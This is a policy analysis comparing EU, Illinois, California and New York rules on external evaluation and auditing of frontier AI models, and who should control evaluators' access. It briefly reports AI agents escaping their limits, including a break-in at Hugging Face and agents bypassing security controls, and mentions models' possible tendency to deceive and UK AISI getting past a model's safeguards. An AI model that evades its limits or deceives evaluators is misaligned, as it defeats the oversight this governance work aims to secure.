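By September the Commission was under pressure to respond to several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their limits, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

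The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work and opened a channel for whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for input on embedded evaluations. There is no public sign so far that the Commission has evaluated a model under Article 92, restricted one or fined a developer.

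### One model from notification to release

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code is training a model with systemic risk. It notifies the Commission on 1 March, as Article 52 of the Act requires, and plans to release the model on 1 June. No exception applies.

| When | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| By 29 March | The developer approves a safety framework with its criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days | The developer writes and approves the framework |
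| March and April | The developer looks for external evaluators | The developer chooses them and must later explain its choice |
| Late April and May | The evaluators test the model, usually for at least 20 business days | The developer sets the terms, which must be adequate under the Code |
| Late May | The developer compares all the evidence with its criteria and allows a safety margin | The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable |
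| 1 June | The developer releases the model and gives the AI Office its Model Report | Nobody outside the company has to approve |
| After 1 June | The AI Office can ask questions, evaluate the model or seek changes. The developer normally updates its report at least every six months | The Commission, with the Court of Justice reviewing any fine |

The Model Report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and say whether external evaluators influenced that decision. It must also describe the access they had and include their reports where confidentiality allows. If there were no external evaluators, the developer must justify their absence. The AI Office can therefore learn about a rushed or shallow evaluation even if the evaluator cannot tell the public. Under the Code, the Office cannot replace the developer's evaluator, but the Commission can appoint its own experts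 under Article 92.

The timing makes it hard to use this information before release. The AI Office may first see the Model Report on 1 June, the day customers get the model. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit a shorter interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later, around 22 June. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead, but the detailed test results can be left for the full report.

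Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not explicitly grant this power, and it has no rule delaying a release while the AI Office runs its tests. The AI Office could still ask questions in April, because it has known about the model since 1 March.

The developer's own staff might also start using the model in April. The European Commission's guidance exempts some models used only inside a company from the rules on placing a model on the market, but not models with systemic risk. If the developer builds the model into a system and puts that system into service for its staff, that could count as placing the model on the market. The developer would then have to send the AI Office a report before any public launch. This could matter a great deal for internal deployment, which has had little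 outside scrutiny so far, but only if the Commission enforces the rules.

### Where the burden of proof lies

The Code places a precautionary burden on a company's internal decisions. Signatories may "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable, and they must justify that conclusion in detail. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess it again.

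However, the developer sets the criteria its own model has to meet. Samwald and colleagues limit that freedom. For the four main dangers, the developer must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Its safety margin must allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities and for safeguards that somebody might get around. So if the hospital tester found nothing after a week of using a chat window, the developer should leave a wider margin than if she had spent a month with access to the weights, though the developer decides how much wider.

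A developer can sell a model in the EU without a licence or prior approval from the Commission. Europe's chemicals law, by contrast, bars companies from selling many substances until they have registered them with safety data. An AI developer must assess and document the risk and hand over its reasoning, but the Commission does not have to agree with that reasoning before the model goes on sale. After that, the Commission needs grounds to intervene. It is better equipped than other governments to find them, because a developer that withholds documents or access is breaking the law.

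### Could a developer comply on paper?

The Code grants evaluators access to a model's internal activity only "as appropriate", a phrase that could mean any of Charnock and colleagues' three access levels. An evaluator who is refused this access may therefore struggle to show that the developer broke the Code. The drafters had a reason to be flexible, since a minor update needs less scrutiny than a model with dangerous new abilities, and a fixed list of tools would soon be out of date. Deeper access also carries security risks, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines possible solutions.

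The period of 20 business days is easier to check, although the Code gives it as an example, not a strict minimum. The external evaluators of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less time than that. Both models came out in 2025, after developers' duties had begun but before the Commission could enforce them. The AI Office can use its questions about external evaluations to find out whether practice has improved. Until it publishes what it expects, developers can defend quite different arrangements as appropriate.

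The exceptions could weaken the rule further. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, calls the clause on safer models "pretty broad ranging". It gives the example of a company that trains three models at once, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company demonstrates that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it may not have to repeat the whole exercise. That is sensible if Sonnet is a weaker version of the same model. But quick benchmarks measure abilities better than they measure a tendency to deceive, and the clause refers only to *known* differences between the models, which excludes any new tendency to deceive that the company has not looked for.

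This exception should rarely cover a new flagship model, which developers usually release because it can do more than the last one. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. A model that skipped parts of the assessment does not seem to qualify, which would make it hard for a company to let small increases in risk build up by comparing each model with the one before. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped, which is a long time for customers to be using a model justified by a comparison that no longer holds.

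The exception for a failed search is easier to abuse. A company could offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept, keep its call open for 20 business days, and report that it found nobody. It would have to explain the failed search in its Model Report, and the AI Office could ask to see the terms it offered. But the Code does not call for presuming that the missing evidence would have been unfavourable, and the company decides how much its absence should count against the model. As a simple improvement, the AI Office could regard a search as genuine only if the company would have to defend in public the access, time and publication rights it offered.

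The AI Office may not have enough people to check all this. Leading developers now release major models every few months, and each one can bring a long technical report and later updates. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk expected the office to enforce the rules gradually and prioritize some areas over others. The scientific panel's 60 experts can help. Under the panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, the Commission pays experts for tasks the AI Office requests, and the experts must be independent of AI companies. The panel can also alert the office to a dangerous model, so the office does not have to spot every problem itself. But outside experts cannot replace permanent staff who follow a developer from one model to the next.

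Finally, a developer can decline to sign the Code or sign only some of its chapters. The Act still requires it to evaluate its models, test them against deliberate attacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can question it, demand access and fine it like any signatory. According to Mätzler, the AI Office expects non-signatories to comply with the contents of the Code's three chapters in some other way. But a developer that has not signed the safety chapter has not promised METR or Apollo access to its models. If it tests them thoroughly with its own staff, the only outsiders with a clear legal right to examine them are the Commission and the experts the Commission appoints.

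## American state laws: compulsory audits and proposed bans on risky releases

Unlike the EU's Code, which developers can decline to sign, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, this is the first such requirement in the United States. The Act does not ban the release of dangerous models. Legislators in California and New York passed such bans, but neither took effect.

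### The Illinois audit

SB 315's audit requirement applies only to "large frontier developers". These companies have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a model this large but too little revenue to meet the threshold would be exempt from the audit, though it would still have to report serious incidents and publish some basic facts about each model.

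Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which mostly concerns the company's frontier AI framework. This is a public document describing how the company manages catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of property damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the use of third parties, and risks from the company's own use of its models, but the company decides what to promise on each.

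The company also chooses the auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. But no official has to approve the choice, so a company that disliked one year's report could hire a more lenient auditor the next. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free computing credits or a separate consulting contract would disqualify an auditor.

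The company must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may require her to read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. "Materials" most naturally means documents, and the Act does not mention running the model, examining its weights or interviewing staff, so an auditor who wants to do these may have to argue that she can't finish the audit without them. If the company withholds something necessary, it breaches the section she is auditing it against, and she can report the breach.

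The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company decides what to redact, for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those reasons allow. Both offices can request access to the report, but the company may redact that version too. METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified, but Illinois gives auditors no such right and lets companies bind them to confidentiality.

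A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, while the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least 3 per cent.

The Act also protects employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It does not list the auditor, so an engineer who tells the auditor about a problem without permission may be in much the same position as the researchers OpenAI dismissed, unless another law protects them.

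### Why a company can pass the audit with a dangerous model

The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Demonstrating this is useful, but a process can work as intended and still be too weak, as is also true under the White House Accord's audits.

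Suppose a company's framework promises that before every release, staff will ask the model 200 questions about biological weapons. If the model answers more than 60 per cent correctly, the company must add safeguards and a vice-president must approve the release. The new model scores 48 per cent, so the company releases it without taking either step. The Illinois auditor checks that staff used the right questions, recorded the score accurately and finished before the release, and she finds that the company complied.

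A safety tester would want to know whether 48 per cent was the best the model could do. She might give a version with reduced safeguards access to scientific software and spend a month working with biologists to improve its answers. If it then scores 75 per cent and can guide a beginner through the hardest step, the model is dangerous even though the auditor's report is correct. The auditor may also have to report a deviation that put nobody at risk, such as when a company promises an external test of every model and skips it for a harmless update.

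Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Charnock and colleagues quote existing policies in which OpenAI says it will work with third parties on evaluations "when available and feasible", and Anthropic says external parties will evaluate its models "as appropriate". An auditor would struggle to prove that either company had broken such a promise. Illinois limits the problem a little by requiring companies to publish and explain any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a company weakens a promise.

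Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could bring the audit closer to a test of safety. If a company says its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, an auditor could reasonably decide that she has to examine the evidence for that claim. But the Act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a company that had run its 200 questions properly would have a good defence.

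Brundage and colleagues would have auditors both verify a company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against regulations, industry best practice and the company's own policies. SB 315 lets a company agree to an audit this broad but doesn't require it to.

### California: rules for auditors, no duty to hire one

California's main law on frontier models is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

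On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the people who might do the checking. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. METR could therefore keep testing models for dangerous abilities without registering, unless it was also checking a company's legal compliance.

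Auditors register by supplying information that includes relevant certifications, the standards they apply and a service description of up to 500 words. The state does not check their competence before registering them, and it must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. It can remove auditors who break the rules, which include bans on auditing their own work and on seeking a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months after the audit before taking such a job, but the final law has no waiting period.

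The most useful rule in AB 1405 may be that the auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access she was given. If a company let her read its policies but not its test results, she has to disclose that in the report. But she gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards instead of some of these rules.

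SB 813 is more selective about auditors. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. They may charge the companies they assess market rates, but their payment may not depend on the result, and the companies may not control them. The agency must also have procedures for suspending auditors. SB 813 creates something like the accreditation scheme that Brundage and colleagues had recommended. They had also recommended an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation.

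But no developer has to use one, and the law expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or releasing a model. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a voluntary framework and says that California had to act because the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

The first versions of SB 813 gave companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a state-approved private body had certified. A digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a weaker benefit, a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person showed otherwise.

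The final law offers companies much less protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A company can show the court its clean audit, and the injured person can argue that the auditor missed the problem. This seems a sensible compromise, because companies would have paid well for a certificate that nearly guaranteed victory in court, and the bodies selling it would have had a strong incentive to issue it too readily. But with less protection on offer, few developers may bother to get an audit.

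A draft that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed would also have created two standards, one for minimum compliance and another, called "advanced safety", for matters such as a system's reliability, security and foreseeable risks. The enacted law has no separate safety standard, though the agency may still write something similar into its criteria.

### The bans on unreasonable risk

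None of these laws sets a level of danger above which a company may not release a model. From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. But the statement covers the company's identity, owners and contact details, and the Act gives officials no power to reject it because a model is unsafe.

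California's legislature tried to set such a limit in 2024 with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling grave harm. It would also have required safety testing before release, as The Hill reports, and held developers accountable for harm.

New York's legislators went a step further in 2025 by passing the RAISE Act, which at first barred the largest companies from releasing any model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (quoted in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Critical harm meant, roughly, 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that it would change. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, a database entry for the version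 enacted that month, still lists a ban on deployments that pose such risks, so the entry alone could mislead readers into thinking that New York has a release standard.

New York's RAISE Act no longer bans risky releases. On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed the amendment that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as the final version. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's comparison of the original and amended texts shows that the amendment removed both the ban and the requirement for a yearly independent audit. Illinois adopted an audit requirement of this kind a few months later.

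### Who would have had to prove what

The clause in the RAISE Act did not require a developer to prove a model safe before release. The developer had to write a safety protocol before release and give it to the authorities, but it did not have to convince anyone that the protocol was good enough. It could release the model on its own judgment, and the state would then have had to take the developer to court.

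Suppose a company had released a model in March, and in May a researcher had shown that it could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat offence, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The attorney general would have carried the burden of proof, as the suing side does in most civil cases, and would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable as well as that the model could help make a virus. That would probably have meant arguing over how likely the harm was, what safeguards the company had used and what it knew in March. The clause covered creating a risk, so the attorney general could have sued before anyone died.

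Most of the evidence on those points would have been inside the company. The yearly audit in the same Act would have helped reveal some of it, so the audit would have been one of the better ways to enforce the rule, but New York dropped both clauses.

MultiState, which tracks state legislation, paraphrased the clause as a ban on releasing a model that the developer determines would create an unreasonable risk. The wording Cooley quotes does not make the ban depend on the developer's judgment. Under MultiState's reading, a company that sincerely but carelessly judged its model safe would not have violated the ban, but under the quoted wording a court could have decided that the company was wrong.

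### The arguments over the bans

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, argued that the largest developers had already promised to test their models for catastrophic dangers and that his bill would make them keep that promise. Anthropic initially asked legislators to remove provisions for enforcement before harm occurred and to focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. After amendments, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Several California Democrats in Congress also objected to the bill. Newsom vetoed it, complaining that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

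That is a fair criticism of where the bill drew its line, but a weak argument against having a release standard. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also singles out the largest developers and differs mainly in what it requires of them. Newsom said that SB 53 struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry grow. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) notes that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the law's transparency rules would give everyone better data about AI systems and the companies that build them. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, but after Newsom signed it, a spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2025) that it could be a path towards harmonising state and federal rules, "if implemented correctly".

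Consistency between states seems to have mattered in New York as well. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes late changes that brought the Act closer to California's law. Companies save effort when two states ask for the same documents, but that saving can't explain why the common version was the one without a ban.

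The better objection is that "unreasonable risk" is vague. A developer can check whether it has published a framework, but it can't be sure how a court will later judge its decision to release a model. Courts apply similar standards to carmakers and doctors, but they have long experience of what careful ones do, and so far they have little such experience with frontier AI.

Under the three states' transparency laws, however, a company could publish an honest assessment that its model might help to kill thousands of people, follow a framework that permits the release anyway, and break none of the laws' central duties. The proposed ban would have given the state grounds to take that company to court. With the bill vetoed and the Act amended, the company would mainly face the threat of a lawsuit from the victims.

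### Federal law and the states

Congress could preempt these laws, meaning override them by statute, but it does not appear to have done so. President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order. According to IAPP, an order issued shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act relies on Justice Department lawsuits against states and cuts to their federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need to win in court or persuade the state to give way. Illinois and California passed new laws after the order.

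Some of the pressure for national rules comes from the states. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that when Newsom signed the two audit laws in September 2026, he called on the federal government to bring in "robust, national regulations". Section 17 of Illinois's Act already provides for national rules. It lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the federal rules require independent audits and incident reports that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The voluntary White House Accord would probably not qualify, since its commitments do not include reporting incidents. Section 17 would not protect Illinois from a weaker federal statute that expressly overrode state law, and such a statute could end the compulsory audits before the first one took place.

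## Should governments or companies set the terms of access?

Illinois and the EU both leave some of the terms of access to companies. Illinois will make the largest developers pay for an audit every year, but each company will choose its own auditor. The European Commission can force a developer to open a model to testers, but under the EU's Code the developer still picks the evaluators who examine the model before release. Governments and companies can divide the four decisions that matter most: what evaluators may examine, who pays them, who controls what they publish, and who can end the arrangement.

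### The case for company control

The companies set out their position in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It describes developers bringing in outside assessors to complement internal testing, at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and show that they can protect secrets before they see any. The Forum calls this current practice, not a standard, but still assumes that the company should set the terms of access.

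One reason to let companies set the terms is that they know their own systems. A company's staff know how they trained the model, which tests it has already undergone and where its tools tend to break. An outsider who set the terms without that knowledge could waste a month testing a version the company has abandoned. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports regulation but concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs.

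People who know a system well can still miss its weaknesses. UK AISI got past OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and the break-in at Hugging Face surprised OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outsiders can find risks that internal teams overlook, and that companies may lack the data or expertise to test in classified areas. The company's knowledge is a good reason to have it explain the system and comment on the test plan. But if it also decides where evaluators may look, they are likely to miss whatever the company has missed.

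Companies also want to move fast. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 about two months after it released GPT-5.5, so a 20-business-day test that began only once the new model was finished would have taken nearly half that time. Officials who set the timetable may ask for too much time, because they may be blamed for a dangerous release but not for delaying a useful product. Companies have the opposite bias, because they earn the revenue from an early release while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. A legal deadline for the testers would deal with most of this problem without letting the company choose how long they get.

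Voluntary access may also produce more candour. A company that invites evaluators has some reason to help them, while a company compelled to give access can hand over only what the law lists. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 but follows a separate policy in practice, and he doubts that anyone could write a rule on risk reports that companies couldn't game. This is a drawback of compulsion, but invitations don't guarantee candour either. OpenAI invited Apollo, but Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't chosen.

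### How far the security argument goes

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the company's safeguards, and the company could never take it back. Someone who learned only the training methods might be able to build a similar model.

Hurel and colleagues tried to make this worry more precise. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access would help somebody cause each kind of harm. "High" means that the access is the main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps substantially, and "low" that it helps only indirectly. They then listed safeguards for most of the harms. Some of the more important combinations are:

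| Access | What could go wrong | Rating | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Somebody gets around the model's safeguards | High | A time limit on the testing, agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Somebody trains a copy of the model on its answers | Medium | Limits on queries, logs of each session |
| Reading weights and internal activity | Somebody steals the model | High | Secure hardware, a system that blocks exports, screening of staff |
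| Changing the weights | Somebody removes the safeguards | High | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment |
| Reading training data | Somebody reconstructs the company's methods | High | Approval case by case, tools limited to the agreed task |

Deeper access to a model is not riskier than chat access in every respect. Hurel and colleagues judge that prompting a model helps jailbreakers more than reading its internals does. They reject a "blanket restriction" and conclude that outside access needs protections matched to each kind of test.

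Suppose the hospital tester asks to read the model's internal activity. If the company objected that this was too risky, the framework would require it to name the risk, here mainly theft or an accidental leak, and then look for a safeguard. The company might have her work in a room that no data can leave, log her session and cancel her credentials on the last day. If she later wanted to fine-tune the model, the company could give her an isolated copy that no customer uses.

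The framework has weaknesses. Google supported the study, the ratings are only indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The framework ranks changing the weights as the most dangerous kind of access, partly because a tester could plant a backdoor, but it lists no safeguard against such tampering. The study also leaves out government regulators. If an agency kept copies of several companies' weights in its own building, a single break-in could expose them all. Testing on the companies' premises would avoid this risk.

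Most of the study's real examples did not involve evaluators. The closest was in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had let the researchers take copies away, which a secure room would have prevented. In another case, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure. Because staff can leak secrets too, access rules should consider how much risk a few screened outsiders add to that already posed by employees with similar access. They probably add little if they work on the company's premises, but nobody seems to have measured it.

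The security argument therefore gives companies a strong claim to shape how evaluators get access, but a weaker claim to decide whether evaluators get access at all. Nor does it justify letting the company define "the minimum information necessary" in advance. The hospital tester didn't know she needed the chain of thought until the model got stuck.

### The case for government control

A company that chooses its tester has a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest. METR takes no payment for its assessments, yet it acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected how it designed its Frontier Risk Report. An auditor in Illinois will know that the company she audits can hire someone else next year. An agency with no model to sell would not have this reason to prefer a lenient tester.

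Governments can also penalize companies for refusing access. OpenAI faced no penalty for releasing GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could check the model's repaired safeguards. In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses it access. The penalty doesn't have to be a fine, but without some penalty, a company with something to hide has good reason to refuse.

The third argument for common terms is that they protect the more open companies. A company that gives evaluators a month and deep access accepts delay, some risk of a leak and possibly an embarrassing report. Its rival can offer a week of access through a chat window and reach customers sooner. Each might accept a month if the other had to do the same, but neither wants to go first. Common terms would also make results easier to compare, which the Frontier Model Forum says is difficult without technical standards.

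Some companies now make part of this case themselves. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would have CAISI lead the testing of the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* explains that the work needs "technical expertise, resources, and access that no state can fully replicate". But CAISI could not block a release under this plan, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* stresses. OpenAI would accept mandatory testing but still decide what to do with the results, and it would get the single national system it wants.

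In September, after several incidents with its agents, OpenAI wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the company asked for common testing protocols, prompt written notice whenever a model bypasses security controls, and mandatory alignment tests before deployment.

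In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they fly. He wanted compulsory third-party testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Unlike OpenAI, he would give the government power to block a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page with the same title as the essay, describes a milder role for evaluators, in which each developer engages at least one to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. This seems to let the developer choose its evaluator.

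On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) sets out in detail. Every frontier company would have to let evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. The evaluators would come from the government or from private organisations that it licenses. Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would share sensitive findings with evaluators or regulators. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and this wait would also give evaluators time to examine the model.

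Mowshowitz supports the principles but asks who would audit the risk assessments and what would happen after a bad result. He points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. A law that required "employee-like access" without defining it would probably meet the same problem. Others think the plan addresses the wrong problem. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, however well evaluators can examine it.

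### Would the rules favour large companies?

Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, argues that Amodei wants to regulate his competitors. It says Anthropic and its associates created or funded most of the organisations able to do the evaluations, and that American rules would not bind Chinese developers. It also cites a complaint that draft legislation from Anthropic would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as "frontier". That is 1 per cent of the roughly 10²⁷ operations used to train today's leading models, and a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

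A compute threshold that low could catch much smaller companies if it stood alone, but Anthropic's June framework paired it with a financial threshold. The rules would apply only to developers that also earned over $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the best current level might cost up to $600,000, or about 0.12 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the revenue test would catch. Delay and staff time would cost more, but these are not small companies. The objection is much stronger against any bill that uses the compute threshold without the financial one.

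The complaint about evaluators deserves more attention, although Hot Air weakens it with insinuations about people's private lives. The field is small, and its members often know each other, move between the same organisations and share funders. If a law made a few groups close to one company the gatekeepers for its rivals, those rivals would have good reason to object. METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that these ties don't determine evaluators' findings, but competitors shouldn't have to rely on that. The disclosure rules and waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would help, as would a larger pool of evaluators.

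Chinese competition limits what an American law can do, but it doesn't justify letting American companies set their own terms, because a law can apply to every model sold in a country, wherever the developer is based. The EU's law works this way, and the Commission reportedly sent its first requests for information to Chinese companies too. Such a law is much harder to enforce for models whose weights are public. A regulator can test such a model without anyone's permission, but by then nobody can withdraw all the copies.

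### Objections to government control

The first problem is finding enough testers. The Frontier Model Forum says that few experts combine deep knowledge of a field such as biology with the skill to bring out a model's full abilities. If six companies each released a major model every two to three months, there would be 24 to 36 models to test each year. A team that spends 20 business days on each model can test about 12 a year. The government would therefore need two or three teams for each danger, or eight to twelve teams for Amodei's four dangers, and they would have no time to write up results or design new tests. A well-funded agency could manage that, and CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Licensed private evaluators could share the work, though agencies and private groups would often compete for the same people.

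Many of those people have worked for the companies, so hiring them risks capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. The agency may share the companies' assumptions, and its staff may hope to return to better-paid jobs. But without such hires, it may not understand what it is testing. The Commerce Department seems to have faced this choice when it reportedly dropped a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher whom it had picked to run CAISI. Still, the risk of capture is a weak argument for letting companies set the terms themselves, since that already gives them whatever a captured agency might.

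Secrecy could do more damage. The Trump administration left its review framework unpublished for months, although the large companies had seen a preview. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks CAISI's testing should stay mostly unclassified because a classified process could become compulsory licensing in practice. The test questions may have to stay secret, but the government can publish the threshold, the timetable and the grounds for a decision.

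The most serious objection is that officials could use access to punish a company they dislike. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over contract terms. In a similar dispute, an administration could demand weights it doesn't need, schedule inspections at the most disruptive time, or delay the company's application by a few weeks. In his June essay, Amodei therefore asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

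Yet company control of access didn't protect Anthropic when the government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline. The government did this without any law on model testing, because it already had broad powers and hardly any published rules for using them on AI. A testing law would give it another power, but could also limit it to acting on stated dangers, require written reasons and let a court review them quickly. The European Commission has to give its legal basis and purpose when it requests information, whereas Executive Order 14409 gives companies no right that they can enforce in court. Whether such limits would restrain a determined administration depends on how fast the courts act. Fable 5 was back online after 19 days, and an ordinary lawsuit takes far longer.

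### Splitting the decisions

Several designs give some decisions to companies and others to someone else. They can also be combined.

Under **guaranteed access with independent selection**, a law would set the minimum access for each kind of model, and a body independent of both the company and the political leadership would pick the evaluator from an approved list. The company could object to an evaluator because of a conflict of interest or a security concern, but it couldn't choose the replacement. The independent body would set the scope of access above the legal minimum, collect a fee from the company and pay the evaluator. The evaluator would write the public report under fixed rules on redaction, and only the body could end the work early. The Commission's power to appoint experts for its own evaluations comes close to this arrangement, though the Commission also imposes the fines.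 The main weakness is that a government could steer every evaluation in the industry by packing the selecting body with allies.

**Accredited auditors with graded assurance.** Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can trust an audit. The Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues instead describe what an evaluator can see. An auditor with access to a model's weights may still have to rely on the company's account of how its staff use the model.

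At the first assurance level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her. At the second, she sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

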